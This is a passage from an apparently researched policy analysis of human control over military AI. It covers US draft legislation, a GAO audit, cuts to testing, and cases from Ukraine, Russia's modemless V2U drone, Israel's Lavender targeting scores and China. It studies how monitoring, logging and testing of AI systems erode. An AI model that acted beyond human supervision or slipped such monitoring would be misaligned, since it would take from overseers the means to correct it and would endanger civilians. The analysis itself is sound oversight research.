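A directive is only as durable as the Secretary's support for it, because the Secretary can replace it. A law is harder to change. On June 10, five days after Trump's memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense act, including a set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. They largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its starting text. Arms Control Today describes the main requirements:

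- operators can supervise the system, intervene, and end its operation, with a fail-safe way to take manual control
- the system gives its controllers enough data to monitor it
- the system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- the Pentagon keeps a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses
- nobody uses AI or autonomy to make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

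The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set standards for testing. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft is not hostile to autonomous weapons.

The records may be the most valuable part, because they would raise the chance of detection in Feaver's model. A log of how software chose a target would let an investigator trace a bad strike to a wrong database entry, a changed setting or an officer who approved it in four seconds. After the school strike at Minab, members of Congress had to ask whether Maven had identified the building, which they could have checked themselves with a log and permission to read it.

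Collecting reports of near misses addresses a problem that Sagan found in nuclear forces. Helicopter pilots also reported near misses with friendly fighters over Iraq in 1993, and commanders did too little in response. A central record would at least make other units and Congress aware of the problem. The record depends on people reporting incidents that embarrass them, so the Pentagon would have to protect those who do.

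Supervision is the hardest requirement to interpret, because an operator cannot call back a drone that has lost its radio link. If the law means that an operator must always be able to reach the weapon, it would rule out the drones that Petraeus and Flanagan expect to keep fighting when jammed. Those drones could comply if a timer and a fixed area count as ways to end an attack, but so could some that few people would call supervised. If lawyers did not settle the question, the Pentagon would.

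The committee also left targeting out of its nuclear ban, although a bill introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons as well as to launch them. A president could therefore make the final decision but choose from options that software had ranked. The committee's text also gives less specific protection against domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals, so it would only partly address the concerns that led Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

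The rules in the committee's draft apparently had not become law by the start of December. The House and Senate first have to agree on a single text, and negotiators often drop or soften provisions. Congress has finished its recent defense acts in December.

### Ten AI projects under audit

On October 14, 2026, auditors at GAO reported on how well the Pentagon follows its existing guidance on "Responsible AI", its program for making AI safe and trustworthy. This guidance is separate from Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to be consistent with that guidance, so neglecting the program also weakens the directive.

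The program is based on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from 2021. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan with 64 tasks for putting them into practice. Its chief AI office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry out the tasks and find the staff. Nearly half of the plan was unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026).

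GAO also surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including some that identify targets on the battlefield, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the requirements for their project were not aligned with the tenets.
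- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Most of the teams had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Finding risks is also to a team's credit, since the teams to worry about are those that haven't looked. The three officials who didn't know about monitoring are harder to excuse, because monitoring after deployment is how anyone would notice that a new version of the software scores buses as launchers, and somebody has to plan and pay for it in advance.

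Ten projects are too few to describe the whole Pentagon. Even if GAO had drawn them at random from all 378, four such answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent. The answers also came from people describing their own projects.

A project can depart from the tenets without breaking any rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the guidance is "a memo, right, at the end of the day", which the department has signaled people should follow. This is a weak kind of formal oversight, because ignoring the guidance carries no penalty.

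Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the long gap in the responsible-AI council's meetings, they ran into problems the council could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan. Air Force officials, who were building their own governance system, struggled to find out what others had done. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting out who does what. GAO also reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the program's vacant staff positions.

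According to GAO, Hegseth's January strategy redefined "Responsible AI" to include models free of company usage rules that might limit lawful military work. The chief AI office had already moved down a level in August 2025, and now reports to the under secretary for research instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier AI recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations to it but had acted on neither by October 22, which shows little because only eight days had passed. But a council charter is only a few pages long, so if the Pentagon still has none in the spring, its agreement will not have meant much.

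### Fewer testers, and less direct contact with Congress

The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's office for operational testing to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Congress created that office in 1983, partly because legislators distrusted the services' tests of their own weapons. It is one of the few bodies inside the Pentagon whose job is to point out problems, and its director reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary.

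In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to 46. Arms Control Today reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could reject that cut, but if it passes both the committee's rules and the requested budget, the office will have a large new duty and a third of its previous funding. Testers elsewhere could take over some of the work, but most of them work for the services or for the programs buying the weapons.

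Software makes the shortage worse. Hegseth wants new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If a supplier releases a version every month and a proper test takes six weeks, each new version will arrive before testers have finished with the previous one. Units will then have to use an old model or an untested one, unless the Pentagon pays for several parallel teams or for automated tests that check most functions overnight.

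Legislators have also lost some of their informal sources. In October 2025 Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered Pentagon personnel, including senior commanders, to coordinate their official dealings with Congress through a central legislative office. A spokesman said the aim was more accurate communication and that Congress would still get its information from the same people. A colonel with doubts about a targeting program is less likely to share them with a committee aide when a political appointee's office arranges the conversation, although a law still protects service members who take complaints to Congress. For most drone programs there is a second office to consult, that of the manager for drones, who leads discussions with Congress about them.

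Each of these changes might be tolerable alone, but together they mean that fewer people are looking for faults and that those who find one will have a harder time making it known outside the Pentagon.

### Had review become too slow?

Officials have a serious reason to want to change the system. An enemy can alter a drone in weeks, and troops may die while a committee is still considering a defense against it. In January Hegseth said that the Pentagon ran on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", NPR reported. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of new guidance meant to shorten the approvals for buying and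 fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The officials' most persuasive example, counter-drone weapons, does little to show that Directive 3000.09 is the obstacle. A gun that automatically shoots at drones attacking a base while an operator watches falls under the same exemption as Patriot, so it doesn't need the extra approvals. Delays to such weapons must come mostly from budgets, contracts and the ordinary tests. No public record shows how long the senior reviews take or which weapons they have held up. Some of the damage may also come from the mistaken belief that the directive is a ban, since engineers don't propose weapons they think are forbidden. Clearer wording would correct that belief without removing any safeguard.

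Testing does contribute to delays, but Congress's auditors have suggested that a program can move faster by testing more, provided that it starts testing earlier. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes, and keep asking users what is wrong. The Pentagon's policies for its largest categories of weapons spending mostly did not require any of this, so testers tended to react to problems after they arose.

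GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five, and rejected one, that the Navy build regular user feedback into its test plans. As of March 2026, they planned to revise the relevant policies on dates ranging from the end of 2026 to January 2028. The Pentagon complains about slowness, but these revisions are due to take much longer than its cuts to the test office did.

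The auditors also found that the policies for software and for urgent purchases already contained some of the better practices. So for AI agents, a shortage of people to follow the testing rules may be a bigger problem than the rules themselves. Having fewer testers will not speed up a test, though a program may finish sooner if the test is skipped.

### Refusals, waivers and dates

The Pentagon could settle much of the argument by releasing records it should already have. For every autonomous weapon since 2012, these would show when a service asked for the senior review, how long the review took, what officials changed or refused, whether the deputy secretary granted a waiver, and when a unit first used the weapon. Totals would be enough, so the names of secret weapons could stay secret.

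If officials had rejected some weapons that a service badly wanted, and the service had complied or fixed the fault, the rules would clearly be constraining the services. If every weapon had passed, the result would be harder to interpret, because services may submit only designs they expect to pass, and investigators would have to look at the designs the services dropped. If units had used weapons before the second approval, or if "urgent" waivers had stayed in force for years, the pessimists would be right on this point. If reviewers had often taken several months over designs and then approved them unchanged, that would support Hegseth's complaint with evidence that the public record now lacks.

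For software that falls outside the directive, GAO could return to the same ten projects in late 2027 and check whether the four teams have changed their requirements and whether the other three officials now know who monitors their systems. It should also examine the systems themselves this time, and ask whether anyone has withdrawn one, even briefly, because of what the monitoring found.

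## Do war and political system change the outcome? Ukraine, Russia, Israel and China

GAO can question ten project teams because Congress gave it that power. Most of the US evidence also comes from years when no enemy was jamming American drones. Other armed forces are adopting AI under heavier attack, or under governments that publish almost nothing. If much the same happens to human control there, the US findings probably reflect how armed forces behave in general.

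Ukraine and Russia are the most useful pair to compare because they are fighting the same war with similar drones under very different governments. Israel is a democracy that used AI to choose targets in a war against an enemy that could do little to jam its systems. China keeps the tightest political control over its army and has not fought a major war since 1979.

### A volunteers' map becomes the army's software

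In 2016 members of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that scouted for Ukrainian troops with drones, began to build a digital map so that soldiers in the Donbas could see the enemy's positions. The map grew into Delta. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces its path to the defense ministry, whose technology center took it over in 2023, and to official adoption across the defense sector in August 2024. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors and weapons.)

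Delta began with a group of volunteers, but some of them joined the armed forces in 2016 and built the first version inside an army unit, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. The story that volunteers outpaced the state is therefore a little too simple.

Units also add to Delta. A territorial defense battalion wrote Vezha, a program for analyzing live drone video, and the ministry's center improved it and built it into Delta in 2024. Crews use another part of Delta to schedule about 106,000 drone missions a month, so that they don't jam one another or compete for the same frequencies. Delta's lead developer counted more than 30 releases in 2022, or about one every 12 days, a pace at which few test offices could have examined each release before soldiers used it.

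Delta has some features an investigator would want. It never deletes data, and each object on the map comes with an image and its source, so an officer who doubts a target can contact the person who reported it. The analyst who noticed that the building at Minab was no longer part of a military base had no such connection to the people planning the strike. But CSIS describes no independent body that approves new versions or reads the old records, and some faulty tools are easier to stop than others.

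| Part of the system | Who changes it | Who is best placed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | The ministry's center | The center, which issues updates and sets each level's access |
| Military apps on a soldier's own phone | The center and outside developers | The Delta team can wipe the phone remotely, but only if the soldier has enrolled it |
| A program that a battalion wrote | The battalion | Its commander, until the ministry takes the program over |
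| A guidance module on a drone | The manufacturer or the unit's engineers | The operator, while the radio link lasts |

Ukraine set up a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in 2024. Such a branch can set common standards for training and equipment, but most drone crews still serve in ordinary brigades, where the branch's commander cannot simply order them to stop using a tool. The new branch has also changed who gets promoted. In June 2025 President Zelensky gave the command to Robert Brovdi, a grain trader before the war who had volunteered in 2022. Brovdi rose to the post in about three years, while Rosen's promotion path takes more than twenty to produce an admiral.

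Ukrainian units also earn points for strikes they can confirm on video, and spend the points on new drones, the Guardian reported in November 2025. Someone looks at the footage, which makes it harder to invent a hit. But the system also gives units a reason to care more about the number of hits than about which strikes they should call off.

### An earlier last chance to refuse

Jamming destroys a great many Ukrainian drones before they reach a target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report that Breaking Defense covered in March 2025, found that AI navigation raised the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones on average for one success:

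- flown by hand: 1 ÷ 0.2 to 1 ÷ 0.1, or 5 to 10 drones
- with AI navigation: 1 ÷ 0.8 to 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1.4 drones

This roughly matches the report's other figure, that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine. The estimates come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have reason to recall the best results, and a success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Even half the improvement would make commanders want the technology. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By April 2026, its Unmanned Systems Forces had received tens of thousands of one American AI-equipped model, the Bumblebee (Rozouvan, Janes, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*).

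The Bumblebee's software identifies possible targets and a person chooses among them. A typical drone strike involves three to six people, and a commander among them still decides whether to attack, so AI guidance mainly takes over the hardest part of the pilot's job. It also changes the last point at which someone can call off the attack. In combat, target-recognition software typically locks on from about a kilometer away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers in 36 seconds. A pilot with a working video link can turn the drone away in that time if a civilian appears. If jamming cuts the link, a guided drone keeps going toward its target, whereas an unguided one would usually miss. Many of the extra hits from AI guidance therefore happen when nobody can call off the attack in its final seconds.

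Half a minute matters much more when the target is a van on a road that civilians use than when it is a tank in a field. Short training adds to the concern, because soldiers can learn to use these autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes and rarely need more than a day. The US Army similarly cut training after it automated the Patriot missile system.

Ukraine's rules on autonomous weapons are unclear. In August 2026, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article in the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported that the defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets. It also reported that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for using AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the prohibition is an internal instruction without a basis in law or public policy. A minister could withdraw such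 an instruction without outsiders noticing.

Someone may already have broken it, or acted before it existed. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier, ten AI-controlled quadcopters flew toward Russian positions with no link to an operator and attacked whatever they found. He said people later flew other drones over the area and saw that the attack had hit a truck and "a couple of soldiers". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and treats the account, which rests on Kokhanovskyy's word alone, as unconfirmed.

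Ukraine best fits the view that control moves to other people, because engineers at the ministry, in companies and in battalions now make choices that pilots once made. It also partly supports the hopeful view, since an army fighting for its country's survival still has people choose most targets. But that may not last. CSIS found that full autonomy was absent mainly because the AI was not good enough, and Ukrainian commanders want as much autonomy as will help them. They plan for people eventually to do little except decide whether to attack.

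In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to use, adapt and help develop Delta. Ukraine will not share combat data with Germany, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). German testers can therefore examine the software, but without the records that best show where it fails.

### Russia bans a chat program

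Russia's authoritarian government tried to control its army's software tightly. From the early 2000s, the defense ministry worked on one system to connect headquarters, sensors and weapons, and wrote detailed standards for it. The tactical part went into production by 2018, but its data links proved unreliable and easy to jam. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* blames organization more than technology. State institutes accustomed to building missiles were still using paper questionnaires to ask future users what they needed.

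So Russian soldiers found their own tools. They used AlpineQuest, a map app for hikers, to plan attacks, and Discord, a chat program for gamers, to stream drone video. In early 2025 a doctored copy of AlpineQuest spread among them and secretly sent out their locations. Russian authorities had banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it through software that hides a user's location, because they had nothing as good.

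Glaz/Groza, which appeared in 2023, also came from volunteers and civilian engineers, but outsiders do not know which ones developed it. A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz calculates the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza calculates how an artillery crew should aim. After the first shell lands, the operator clicks on the crater and Groza corrects the aim. The system cut the time between detection and impact from hours to minutes. A person still picks the target, but if the coordinates are wrong, an investigator might have trouble finding out who wrote the program.

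The ministry now wants to regain control without losing speed. In August 2025 it announced Svod, a system to give units a shared picture of the battlefield, and planned to test it in the field that fall. By January 2026 Russia was still preparing to roll it out, and analysts saw it as a remedy for rigid command and slow decisions, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”*. The ministry is also building a database that links each drone pilot's video to a personal number, which makes it harder to claim false hits. In Feaver's terms, this raises the chance of detection on the question the ministry cares about, which is whether pilots are destroying the enemy.

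Russia's generals have mostly let volunteers experiment and then paid to expand what worked. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes one example, the Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that began in garages and cost about $300. Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. All mass-produced versions have basic AI. Once an operator locks onto a target, the drone follows that moving shape even if it loses contact with the operator, but it cannot recognize whether the shape is a tank.

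Ukrainian and Russian software therefore developed in much the same way, starting at the grassroots and later moving into a ministry. This is fairly good evidence that war matters more than the political system in determining where such tools come from, but weaker evidence about who can object to them. A Russian draft law of March 2026 would regulate civilian AI from September 2027, but would exempt defense and security.

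### What a missing modem proves

The V2U, a small attack drone, is Russia's clearest departure from human control. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reported that Ukrainian military intelligence described the drone in June 2025 and dated its first known combat use to February of that year, in the Sumy region. At that time the Institute for the Study of War was skeptical, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, that either side's drones could do without an operator, but evidence from later wrecks challenged that view.

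| Claim about the V2U | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Later models had no radio link | Ukrainian specialists found no modem in drones they recovered | Fairly firm, although the examiners are all on one side of the war |
| It can select its own target | A small Nvidia computer on board, with software for recognizing objects | Likely, but this shows what the drone can do, not what it did on a given flight |
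| Groups coordinate by sight | Painted wing markings, and formations of six or seven | Bondar's inference from images |
| A group left its planned mission to attack vehicles and civilians | A report of seven drones circling before an attack in May 2025 | Weak, since drones recovered that June and July still had modems |

The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov had reported at least three drones without a modem by September 2025, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. Bondar dates the change to October and November. In both accounts, nobody could have recalled those drones after launch.

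They do not show how much the people who launched the drones had decided in advance. An officer might have sent one to a strip of forest that held only soldiers, or to a town. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that software can readily recognize a howitzer, but both armies also move troops in civilian vehicles, which look the same whoever is inside. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon and keeps using it despite civilian casualties. That seems right, and it supports the pessimists' strongest argument, since Russia removed the modem to defeat jamming. Ukraine faces the same jamming but has so far mostly not gone as far. Political choice may explain the difference, but so may access to parts or Ukraine's dependence on Western allies who would object.

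### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known reports of AI targeting concern the first weeks of Israel's war in Gaza, in late 2023. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as likely militants. Officers checked a sample of its results and found about 90 percent correct, and the army then let them treat its list almost as an order. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

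At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or less than nine days of continuous work. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 of those people would not have been militants even by the army's own standard. Nobody has shown that the army attacked everyone on the list. The officers also said that the number of targets depended on the threshold their superiors set, and that superiors pressed them for more targets. It matters who chooses this threshold, because the choice decided whether thousands of people might be killed.

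The Israeli military denied the central claim. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then found a recorded lecture from February 2023 in which an officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find members of armed groups by ranking people who resembled known members. The lecture is hard to reconcile with the denial, although the officer also said that people made the decisions. The military's rule about examining targets and the officers' account of what they did could both be accurate if practice had departed from the rule within days.

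Later reporting shifted some attention from the software to military commanders. The New York Times found in December 2024 that commanders had issued an order on the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, a much higher limit than before. It also found that the military had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI to find more. The military tightened some of its rules from November 2023, but they remained looser than before the war.

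The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that an intelligence officer had reviewed files in which the only incriminating evidence was a spreadsheet labeled "finals" in Arabic, which was a list of students taking an exam. The officer caught the error by reading the document, which takes longer than 20 seconds. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants as dead or probably dead as of May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 dead. The military disputed the figures. They also cannot be used to separate the effect of AI from the effects of permissive rules, heavy bombs and crowded streets.

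Gaza supports the pessimists more strongly than Ukraine does, because control weakened there without the usual excuses for haste. Nobody was jamming the officers' computers, and a man asleep at home does not require a decision within minutes, as an incoming missile does. Control should have been easy to keep under those conditions. Israel is also a democracy with military lawyers, a free press and courts, but they did not prevent the loss of control in the first weeks. They may have made a difference afterward, since officers talked to reporters and reporters could publish. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli defense ministry unit after the Guardian reported that Israel was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Microsoft learned of this use from journalists, and Anthropic likewise could not have detected such a use by the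 Pentagon.

### A party's army and its machines

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, not the state. Xi Jinping heads both the party and the commission that commands the PLA. In most units, a commander shares authority with a political officer of equal rank, and a party committee makes the important decisions. Timothy Heath of RAND, a US research organization, argued in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025) that the PLA exists mainly to keep the party in power, and noted that troops may spend up to 40 percent of their training time on political topics.

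The same army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command. A 2019 Chinese defense white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), which draws on Chinese military writings, describes strategists who expect combat to become too fast for the human brain, forcing people to leave most decisions to machines. Petraeus and Flanagan gave much the same warning nine years later.

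Scholars disagree about whether a party like this should welcome such machines. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI could appeal to autocrats because it lets them rely on fewer people. Xi has reasons to distrust his officers. The party expelled He Weidong, one of the army's two most senior generals, in October 2025, and placed the other, Zhang Youxia, under investigation in January 2026. The party also doubts its officers' ability. Dennis Blasko, a former US military attaché in Beijing, has translated years of complaints in the Chinese military press about the "five incapables", commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that planned well and posed no risk of disloyalty would seem to solve both problems.

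But it could also weaken the party's hold. In October 2025 Reuters described a system at Xi'an Technological University, built on the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, which its developers said could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. If commanders acted at that speed, the party committee would have no time to meet first and could only approve the result afterward. Political officers are trained to judge whether a colonel is loyal, but they have no comparable way to judge a model. Engineers who could alter the model would gain influence that the party would have to monitor, and many of them work outside the traditional arms industry. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou found in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) that universities and newer private firms won many of the PLA's AI contracts in 2023 and 2024.

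Chinese experts share some of these doubts. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found concerns that AI was hard to understand, easy to deceive and liable to escalate a war. The PLA's newspaper argued in April 2025 that AI should assist commanders without replacing them, according to the South China Morning Post. These worries fit the hopeful view's prediction that military professionals will want to stay in charge, though a loyal officer would publish the same worries in any case.

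The party may not have to choose, because it could keep AI away from decisions to attack while using it to watch the officers who make them, much as Russia tracks its pilots. Control would then move from colonels to Beijing. This seems the most likely outcome, but it is an inference from the party's interests, and nobody outside China has good evidence of how officers in a Chinese headquarters treat AI recommendations.

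### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

China's public promises still allow it many kinds of autonomous weapons. In 2018 it endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody can switch off and that teach themselves new abilities beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want to buy such a weapon, and the definition might not cover the V2U.

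The clearest commitment between the two governments covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the White House recorded that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

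Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even a written commitment would not have required much, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name is involved in the decision. A channel for reporting AI incidents, which the United States announced after an earlier summit in September, could be more useful, because each side would have to tell the other when something had gone wrong.

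### Evidence from closed systems

Ukraine could provide more evidence than any other country on whether war weakens human oversight. After the war, a commission could use the data stored in Delta to check whether units rejected fewer targets in desperate months than in quiet ones. Germany will provide a second comparison if it adopts Delta in peacetime. If German units also stopped questioning what the software showed them, war could not be the main cause. In Israel, an inquiry with access to a random sample of Lavender files could establish how long officers spent on each file, how many they rejected and how many of the people they approved as targets were civilians. Israel has not published such a study.

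Much less information is likely to come out of Russia. The best evidence about the V2U drone comes from wreckage that Ukraine collected and described. Wreckage can show that a drone had no modem, but it matters more what area and targets its operators had set, and whether they were punished when it killed civilians. A recovered mission file might show the area and targets. Finding out whether anyone was punished would require a defector, a leak or a Russian court willing to investigate.

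Researchers studying China rely on journals, newspapers and purchase notices, which show what the army wants or what its writers are allowed to say. A contract that required manual approval, with a minimum time for review, would be modest evidence of human control. Accounts of exercises in which a commander overruled the software would be stronger evidence, especially if they included what happened to the commander's career afterwards. If the army promoted such officers, that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that Xi wants machines because he distrusts people. No such records are public, so for now, confident claims that autocracies will hand more decisions to AI than democracies do are mostly about Russia.
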